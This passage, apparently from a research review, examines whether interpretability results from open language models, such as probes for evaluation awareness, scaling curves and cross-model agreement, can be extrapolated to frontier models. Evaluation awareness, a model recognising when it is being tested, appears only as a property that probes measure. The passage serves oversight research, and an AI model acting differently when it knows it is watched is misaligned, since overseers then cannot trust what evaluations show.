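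Even the wider interval lies entirely below 0.5, where the signal would be reversed. Manek's measure takes the best of dozens of layers, which would almost always score above 0.5 by chance alone, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong even though the three points fit a line almost perfectly. The line crosses 0.5 at about 100 billion parameters, so the true trend has to flatten before that.

### Errors that the formula leaves out

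With 400 test prompts, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.025, or a 95% margin of about 0.05 either way. The Qwen scores range from 0.69 to 0.79. If all six models had the same true score, independent sampling errors would produce differences this large only about 1% of the time. So the models probably do differ, but their scores don't follow the order of their sizes. Gemma 2's score falls by 0.17 from 2B to 27B, which is more than four times the standard error of that difference, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

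The measurement can also depend on the chat template, the format that marks where a user's message begins and ends, and more test prompts wouldn't fix this. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on GPT-OSS 20B, the default gave a much higher best score than the other two. The choice of template, like the choice of prompt, can therefore distort a trend.

A small training set can itself make a probe's performance rise with model size. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Qwen2.5. One of their two types of probe needed about 8,200 labelled examples to get halfway from guessing to its best performance in the 0.5B model, but only 240 in the 72B model. If evaluation awareness behaves similarly, probes built from 203 contrasting examples will work better on larger models even if all the models contain the same information. This could explain part of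 the rise that Chaudhary and colleagues found, but not the fall in Gemma 2.

Choosing the best layer also favours larger models, because they have more layers to choose from. Qwen2.5 has 24 layers at 0.5B and 64 at 32B. If a model had no signal and its layers' scores varied independently, then with 400 prompts the best of 24 layers would score about 0.56 on average, and the best of 64 about 0.57. The scores of neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real bias is probably smaller. It is too small to create a large trend, but it makes weak signals hard to interpret. For example, Gemma 2 27B's score of 0.586 is not far above what a model with no signal might get.

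To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another. They can also give every model the same number of candidate layers. For one type of probe, Wu and Wei considered only five relative depths in each Qwen2.5 model, from 0.4 to 1.

The formula also assumes that the errors of different models are independent. Models in one family often share training data, and distillation or pruning can make their errors more correlated. A quirk in the test prompts can also shift every score in the same direction, and adding models doesn't average that out. Half of the ten models listed for the power law of Chaudhary and colleagues are from Gemma 3, and the only one above 27B is Llama 3.1 70B. The top of the curve therefore depends on a single model from another family. If Llama models have a stronger signal than Gemma models of the same size, the signal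 will seem to rise with size even if it doesn't.

Finally, most series have only one training run at each model size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by training Pythia models with different random seeds, which change the initial parameters and the order of the data. Including the original models, the study had ten runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Its probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, gave results that improved with model size and varied little between seeds. This is encouraging for studies of how such measures change with size.

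But two of the ten 410M runs were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their performance on standard tests dropped sharply. If a developer had released one of these two runs as the largest model in a series, it would have looked unexpectedly weak, and nobody could have told from one run whether size was the cause. Normal runs can also differ. Models of the same size with different seeds reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions but agreed only moderately on individual answers.

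van der Wal and colleagues didn't train anything above 410M because of the cost. It is therefore unknown how often such outliers occur at the sizes in most scaling series, or whether developers would notice them and restart the run.

### Curves that agree until they leave the data

A researcher also has to choose the shape of the curve, and a few points rarely show which shape is right. For example, the AUROC scores for Manek's three smallest Qwen models (0.5B, 1.5B and 3B) can be fitted with a straight line, or with a power law for the probe's error, 1 − AUROC, which can approach zero but never become negative. The two curves differ by less than 0.003 at those sizes. At 32B, the line predicts 0.92 and the power law 0.88. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the line predicts an impossible 1.13 and the power law 0.95. The power law is the more sensible choice, but its prediction at 32B is still far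 above the measured 0.730, because the scores rise across the three smallest models and then turn down at larger sizes.

The power law of Chaudhary and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it describes an AUROC's distance from 0.5, which can't exceed 0.5. If that distance were 0.2 at 7B and 0.3 at 70B (invented numbers, since the paper gives no exponent), it would grow by half with each tenfold increase in size, reaching 0.45 at 700B. It would pass 0.5 at about 1.3 trillion parameters, and the predicted AUROC would exceed 1. The curve has to flatten before then, but it may not be possible to tell where from the measured models.

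*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of different curve shapes. The study used models built to be interpretable, with a "concept module" between the last layer of a transformer and its output. The module splits each activation into concepts from a library of more than 33,000, further concepts that the model discovers on its own, and a remainder. The researchers trained small models over a thousandfold range of compute, measured four properties of the module, and used the results to predict the same properties in Steerling-8B, a much larger model of the same kind.

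They used two types of curve. The first depends only on training compute and has three adjustable constants. The second depends separately on the numbers of parameters and training tokens and has five.

| Measure | Better | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting library concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between library and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
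| Share of the output that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept and its label (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Both curves came close on three of the four measures. On the fourth, the overlap between the two kinds of concept, they missed in opposite directions. The second curve fit the small models much better there, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.94 versus 0.75, but its prediction for the large model was further off. The same happened with the match between concepts and labels, though both errors were small. The extra constants help a curve fit the measured points, but they don't guarantee accurate predictions for larger models.

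Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a summary by the company that built Steerling-8B, describes the model's overlap as better than predicted. This is true only of the first curve. The second curve predicted much less overlap than the model has.

Some of the successful predictions were also easy. On the company's fitted surface, a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens already has a detection error of 0.0023, so guessing that the 8B model would have about the same error would also have been nearly right.

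The models' ordinary prediction loss was a harder test. Madsen and colleagues used a curve that levels off to predict a loss of 2.61, and measured 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic axes predicted about 2.25, an error about four times as large.

These results show that small models can predict some internal properties of a larger one, at least when one team trains the whole series for this purpose. The small models shared the same data and training schedule, unlike those in most commercial families. However, Steerling-8B's training data was broader and included code, mathematics and synthetic text. Training also directly rewarded three of the four properties measured. Guide Labs says the measures test "the specific interface that the architecture was trained to provide". Developers don't train ordinary models to keep features separate or to give them recognisable meanings. Steerling therefore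 provides little evidence about whether a circuit or an SAE feature in Llama or Qwen would follow an equally predictable curve.

### Predicting models left out of the fit

The most direct way to test a trend is to fit the curve without the largest model and check how well it predicts that model's result. Wu and Wei, from the University of Washington and Anthropic, did this for ordinary models on a larger scale than any of the studies above. They took 20 base models from five families, including all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, and trained probes on them to recognise six things, such as false statements, harmful requests and attempts to trick a model into helping.

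To keep the probes from relying on vocabulary, Wu and Wei built their data from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true text states that a particular person served in the United States Army, and the false text replaces the Army with the United States Marine Corps. Each dataset has up to a million labelled examples for training and 36,000 for testing. That is 90 times as many test items as in the evaluation-awareness studies, so the sampling error for a given AUROC would be roughly a tenth as large if the items were independent.

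With the larger type of probe, which reads every layer, the error in recognising false statements fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 in the 72B model. It followed the curve

*E* = 0.147 *N*<sup>−0.216</sup>,

where *E* is 1 − AUROC and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. No model was more than 0.012 away from it. The best single layer for a simpler probe was also at a similar relative depth in every model, between 0.64 and 0.80. The family that looks erratic in Manek's study can thus follow a smooth curve when researchers measure another property with far more data.

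The 7B and 32B models do worse than Wu and Wei's curve predicts, and they are also the two models whose scores dip in Manek's series. Some of the ups and downs that Manek found may therefore reflect real differences between the Qwen models. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B, which might contribute to its worse results, although Wu and Wei found that the number of layers generally predicts a probe's error less well than the number of parameters.

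With seven sizes, Wu and Wei could also test how many a researcher needs. They fitted the curve for false statements to every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes and compared the exponents. The last column of the table shows what each exponent implies for a model ten times as large.

| Neighbouring sizes in the fit | Largest size divided by smallest | Size of the exponent | Share of the error left in a model ten times as large |
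|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–3 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 27–121% |
| 3 | 4–6 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 52–79% |
| 4 | 10–15 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 57–68% |
| 5 | 21–30 | 0.18 to 0.24 | 58–67% |
| 6 | 47–66 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 62–63% |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 | 61% |

With two sizes, even the direction of the trend is uncertain. With three, the direction is right in every case, but the slope varies almost threefold. The slope settles at around four sizes spanning a tenfold range. The ranges for five and six sizes are narrow partly because these runs share most of their models. The trend in the table is also smooth, with little measurement error, so a noisier measure would need more sizes.

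In the hold-out tests, Wu and Wei fitted the curve to at least the three smallest models of a family and recorded a prediction for the next size up before measuring it. With the largest training sets, 52 of the 72 predictions (72%) were within 0.02 of the measured error. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were that close when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 were when it used six. These tests aren't completely independent of the data, since Wu and Wei also used the full Qwen2.5 series to develop their formulas. This concern applies less to the predictions for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

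Predicting the next size is a fairly easy test, because models close in size are often similar. Wu and Wei therefore compared the power law with the simplest forecast, that a larger model will have the same error as the largest one already measured. They used the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models to predict the errors of the four larger ones.

| Model predicted | Power law within 0.02 | "Same as 3B" within 0.02 |
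|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

At 7B, the power law came within 0.02 of the measured value no more often than a forecast of no change. But for 32B and 72B together, it came that close in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the no-change forecast and 14% for a straight line through the same three models. Its advantage over the no-change forecast was 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 77. The interval is wide because the 22 predictions come from only 11 combinations of task and probe, which Wu and Wei treated as the independent units.

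These same three sizes predicted evaluation awareness at 32B poorly. Three sizes can therefore be enough to forecast one property but badly misleading for another in the same model family. A researcher who has only the three smallest models can't tell which case applies, so a successful forecast for false statements is no reason to trust one for evaluation awareness.

Qwen2.5 72B could help settle the dispute over evaluation awareness, since neither study included it. Extrapolating from Manek's six scores gives a predicted AUROC of 0.74 for this model, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.91. Almost any likely result would fall inside that interval, so measuring the model in the same way would settle little. Researchers would first need a better test, with thousands of prompt pairs that differ only in a detail that reveals an evaluation. They could then measure the six smaller models again, using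 separate prompts to choose the layers, and publish predictions with intervals from several curve shapes before testing the 72B model.

Such a test still couldn't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs, because Alibaba released only one run per size. Pythia's ten seeds could show how much the measure varies between runs, but only up to 410M parameters, and models that small may not recognise an evaluation at all.

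## How far beyond the largest open model a trend can reach

A frontier model may be bigger than the largest model in an open series, its developer may have designed and trained it differently, and it may have abilities that no open model has. A trend across model sizes is evidence only about the difference in size.

The difference in size may be modest. Qwen2.5 spans a 147-fold range of sizes, and Kimi K3, the largest open model, is about 39 times as large as Qwen2.5 72B. Differences in design can matter more. Wu and Wei's curve for recognising false statements predicts an error of 0.026 for K3 if its size is taken as its 2.8 trillion total parameters, but 0.054 if only the 104 billion it uses for each token are counted. They fitted the curve to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so the fit can't show which count is the right one to use.

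Comparisons between families are better evidence about differences in design. A mechanism that appears in models from several developers, with different attention layers and training data, is more likely to appear in another model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared models whose attention covers only earlier text with models whose attention covers text in both directions. It found that attention type was a better predictor of the similarity between two models' middle layers than developer or training data. Models that write text one token at a time share the first type, so this is mildly encouraging for predictions across families, but a second similarity measure gave no clear answer.

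Neither kind of comparison helps with abilities that no open model has, because there is nothing to measure. Guessing how a model will carry out such an ability is also risky. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, by using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. The developer can study a new ability directly. Outsiders can publish a prediction and test it once an open model gains the ability, which has recently taken months rather than years.

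### Why models might converge

The best argument for extrapolating is that models trained on similar data for similar goals may have few good solutions to choose from. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give three reasons why larger models should become more alike:

- A representation that has to serve many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations will do.
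- Two small models may each settle for a different approximation of the best representation, while two large ones can both reach it.
- Training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger models, which would keep them from using their extra capacity for needlessly complicated ones.

They also show that convergence would occur in an idealised world. Suppose that images and texts are one-to-one records of the same events, and that a model learns to tell whether two records come from around the same time. Its best representation *f* then satisfies

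*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ] + constant.

The right-hand side depends on how often events *a* and *b* occur together, not on whether the model was trained on pictures or words, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. But real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and language models learn by predicting text rather than by this task.

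As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more benchmark tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each captioned image, they found the ten nearest captions according to the language model and the ten nearest images according to the vision model, then measured the share of items that were on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the share reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two neighbours in ten, though 16 times what chance would give. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

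Copying what followed an earlier occurrence of a word helps a model of any size predict text, so larger models probably still do it. This would explain why researchers keep finding induction heads, which do this copying, in models of different sizes and families.

### What remains after calibration

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two biases that make larger models look more alike. The first affects several common measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of items, including centred kernel alignment (CKA). Even for two unrelated models, the CKA score is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width of the representations and *n* is the number of items, so wider models score higher on the same items. The second bias favours deeper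 models, because researchers usually report only the best-matching pair of layers and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers many times. If *s* is the original score and *τ* a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

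max( (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0 ).

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extended this result beyond close neighbours. In each model, the researchers linked all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this agreement also generally rose with model capacity. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

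Other critics question how detailed the agreement is. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, and the share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Finding the same ten neighbours among millions is a much finer test. When they enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion, agreement stayed stable, so the models seem to share broad categories but not the arrangement of items within them. They also found that agreement rises with language ability but levels off in recent models.

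The quality of the captions may explain part of that plateau. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that general knowledge across 21 language models had a correlation of 0.46 with alignment to a vision model on the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that model capacity alone is unlikely to explain alignment, because a representation depends on the data as well as the model.

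Most of this debate is about language and vision models, which are harder to compare than an open model and a frontier model, which both process text. Pairs of language models agree much more. Herbst and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.5 between Qwen3 8B and another language model, compared with at most 0.143 between Qwen3 8B and a vision model. But this is only one pair of language models, so it doesn't show how agreement changes with size. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar mechanisms, or vice versa. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed in function although their internal representations did not match.

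### How a smooth curve can hide sudden changes

Extrapolation fails if a larger model replaces a mechanism or adds one that smaller models lack. The name circuit may have been replaced between two sizes of Qwen2.5, and the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla 70B is absent from smaller models.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how such changes could occur while a model's overall loss falls smoothly. They suppose that models learn separate facts and skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. The *k*-th most common skill is useful with probability

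*p*<sub>k</sub> ∝ *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with *N* parameters learns the first *n* skills, where *n* is proportional to *N*. If each skill also reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it is useful, the avoidable loss that remains depends on how often the text calls for a skill the model lacks:

Σ<sub>k>n</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> ∝ *n*<sup>−α</sup> ∝ *N*<sup>−α</sup>.

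This is a power law in model size. The curve is smooth because it averages over a very large number of small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some more frequent than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. They trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons. For each subtask, networks below a rough threshold size failed and larger ones succeeded, yet the average loss followed a power law.

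Loss in the Pythia models was measured to follow a power law in model size, with α = 0.083. According to the theory, a model ten times as large has ten times as many skills, so the smaller model lacks 90% of them. But the avoidable loss falls by only 17%, because the new skills are rarely needed. A researcher who saw only the loss curve would have little idea how many skills the larger model had gained.

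The evidence from Pythia is mixed. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because most predictions draw on many skills. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any curve could be a sum of enough small steps.

The theory also supports some extrapolation. It predicts that larger models keep the skills of smaller ones and add rarer ones, so a mechanism found in a small model should still exist in a large one. But the theory does not cover cases where a larger model replaces that mechanism with a better way to do the same thing.

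Even models of the same size can learn different methods. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with an unusual, nonlinear output layer. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, but with others it reached about 95% accuracy without that structure. Ordinary language models have a linear output layer, which may give them less freedom in which method they learn.

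### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

The most direct test so far of whether open models can explain closed ones comes from Meta. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models from four families:

- Qwen2.5 0.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B
- Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. A model's preference for one answer is

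ℓ(*x*) = log *P*(true) − log *P*(false).

The researchers then removed one sentence *i* of the prompt at a time and measured how much the preference changed:

Δℓ<sub>i</sub> = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without sentence *i*).

This change is called the sentence's attribution. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' preferences, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions. A value of 1 means one model's values predict the other's perfectly, apart from a difference in scale. Both measures require only the probabilities of a few tokens, which some commercial services provide.

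The table gives the median across pairs of one open and one closed model. Two tasks with more than two possible answers use a related measure, so values are best compared within a row.

| Task | Agreement on answers | Agreement on which inputs matter |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, removing sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, removing single words | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| ANLI: does one statement follow from another? (three rounds) | 0.410–0.475 | 0.203–0.239 |
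| WinoGrande: which of two options fills the blank? | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| RACE: reading exam with four options | 0.751 | 0.314 |

Noise explains little of the models' disagreement about sentences. Repeated runs of the same models were consistent enough to allow a score of at least 0.913 for any pair. The models' actual score is also well above what they would get if their attributions didn't depend on the sentences' content. The score across all pairs was 0.175 when the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences that had the same role and position in the prompt and for which the models had given the same answers.

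Much of the agreement on answers only reflects that both models are usually right, so the gap between 0.669 for answers and 0.404 for attributions doesn't show that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons. Among questions where the correct answer was "true" and both models gave it, the median across all pairs was 0.214 for answers and 0.559 for attributions, which means models agreed more about which sentences mattered than about how confident to be.

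Three of the six models in the "closed" group are large Llama models, whose weights are public. Chlenski and colleagues used them through a commercial service because they lacked the computing power to run them. Only half of the 30 pairs behind each median therefore include a GPT or Gemini model. The study left out Claude and GPT-5 models because their services don't provide probabilities, so its results are little evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

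The study gives only limited evidence on how large a stand-in has to be. Qwen2.5 0.5B agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwen models. On the hardest round of ANLI, leaving out the 0.5B model raised average agreement on answers among the Qwen models from 0.135 to 0.278. Leaving out the 8B model raised it among the Llama models from 0.600 to 0.716. Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the five open models, was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. These results suggest that very small models make poor stand-ins, but they don't suggest that agreement keeps rising with size.

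Post-training may account for part of the effect of size. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the typical preferences for true and false statements moved further apart as size increased, while in the base models both stayed near zero at every size. Models from the same family seemed to match slightly better. The median attribution score was 0.450 for Llama 3.1 8B paired with larger Llama models, compared with 0.393 for open and closed models from different families, but the first figure comes from only three pairs.

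An open model's behavior can also show where its predictions about a closed model are more reliable. Chlenski and colleagues picked out the third of questions on which Qwen2.5 14B's answer depended most on a single sentence of the passage. On those questions, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other questions. Guessing would match 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match 63% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did nearly as well as Qwen, matching the six closed models 70–84% of the time, compared with 76–86% for Qwen.

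The method works less well for a closed model's mistakes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence was most influential for both only 40–49% of the time, even on the questions where Qwen was otherwise most reliable. This is a serious limitation, since these mistakes are often what researchers most want to explain.

These experiments did not test circuits. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it differently, or use the same circuit but weigh the evidence differently. The researchers compared attention patterns in the five open models and found them very similar, with a median agreement of 0.904. But on BoolQ, one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's sentence attributions. Similar internal measurements are therefore weak evidence that two models reach an answer for the same reasons.

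### Which claims reach furthest

The safest prediction about a frontier model is that it represents a particular concept. Models of many sizes represent places and share concepts across languages, and relations among concepts were nearly identical in three families. Saurez and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to keep working. Attention and the output layer read the residual stream through linear maps, so any property they read this way must occupy the same directions in every context. Their theorem assumes that the property can be read linearly, so it explains how a model represents a concept but not which concepts it has. The absence of a concept can't be predicted from smaller models, because a concept missing from a small model may well exist in a larger one.

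Claims about general algorithms extend the next furthest, provided that the small model already does the task well. Pythia models of several sizes used similar steps to choose "Mary", and Llama and Qwen models of very different sizes use lookbacks to track beliefs. This kind of claim can fail in more ways, because a larger model may have room for a better method. Claude's silent arithmetic and rhyme planning also didn't show up in the replication on a 27B Qwen model, so two capable models may not share an algorithm even when they represent the same concepts.

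Relative depth is less dependable, although some results are consistent. In the five open models that Chlenski and colleagues studied layer by layer, agreement on attributions stayed below 0.08 for the first 55% of the layers and rose sharply between 55% and 70%. In Wu and Wei's study, the best layers for detecting false statements also stayed at a similar relative depth. But the heads that read labels from a prompt start earlier in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3 4B, and the best layer for evaluation awareness moved from late to early as models grew. Even a correct prediction is of limited use to outsiders, because they can't look inside a closed model and may not know how many layers it has.

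A specific head or direction is unlikely to carry over from open models to a frontier model. Heads change roles during training and form in different layers when researchers retrain the same model. Chlenski and colleagues studied directions by comparing how removing a sentence shifts the activations of two open models. The models agreed well on the size of the shift (0.843), but poorly on how closely it lined up with the direction separating "true" from "false" (0.201). When they removed only sentences from the passage, the scores fell to 0.599 and 0.137. This fits the finding that models agree on which representations are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Armstrong and colleagues could translate directions between models, but only by using activations from both, which a closed model doesn't provide.

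Numerical thresholds reach least far. In the quantization model, the size at which a skill appears depends on how often the training text calls for it:

*N* ∝ *p*<sup>−1/(α+1)</sup>.

With Pythia's exponent, a skill that is half as common needs a model 1.9 times as large, and one that is a tenth as common needs one 8.4 times as large. This may be why the multiple-choice task needed a much larger model in Chinchilla than in newer families. Outsiders don't know the mix of training text behind a frontier model, so they can't correct for this effect.

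Measures that change smoothly with model size are hardly safer to extrapolate. When the trend for evaluation awareness in Qwen2.5 was extended to the size of Kimi K3, the prediction interval was too wide to be useful. Even loss, which usually follows size closely, can depart from its trend. Michaud and colleagues fitted their Pythia curve to only the six smallest of seven models because the largest, with 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, didn't lie on it.
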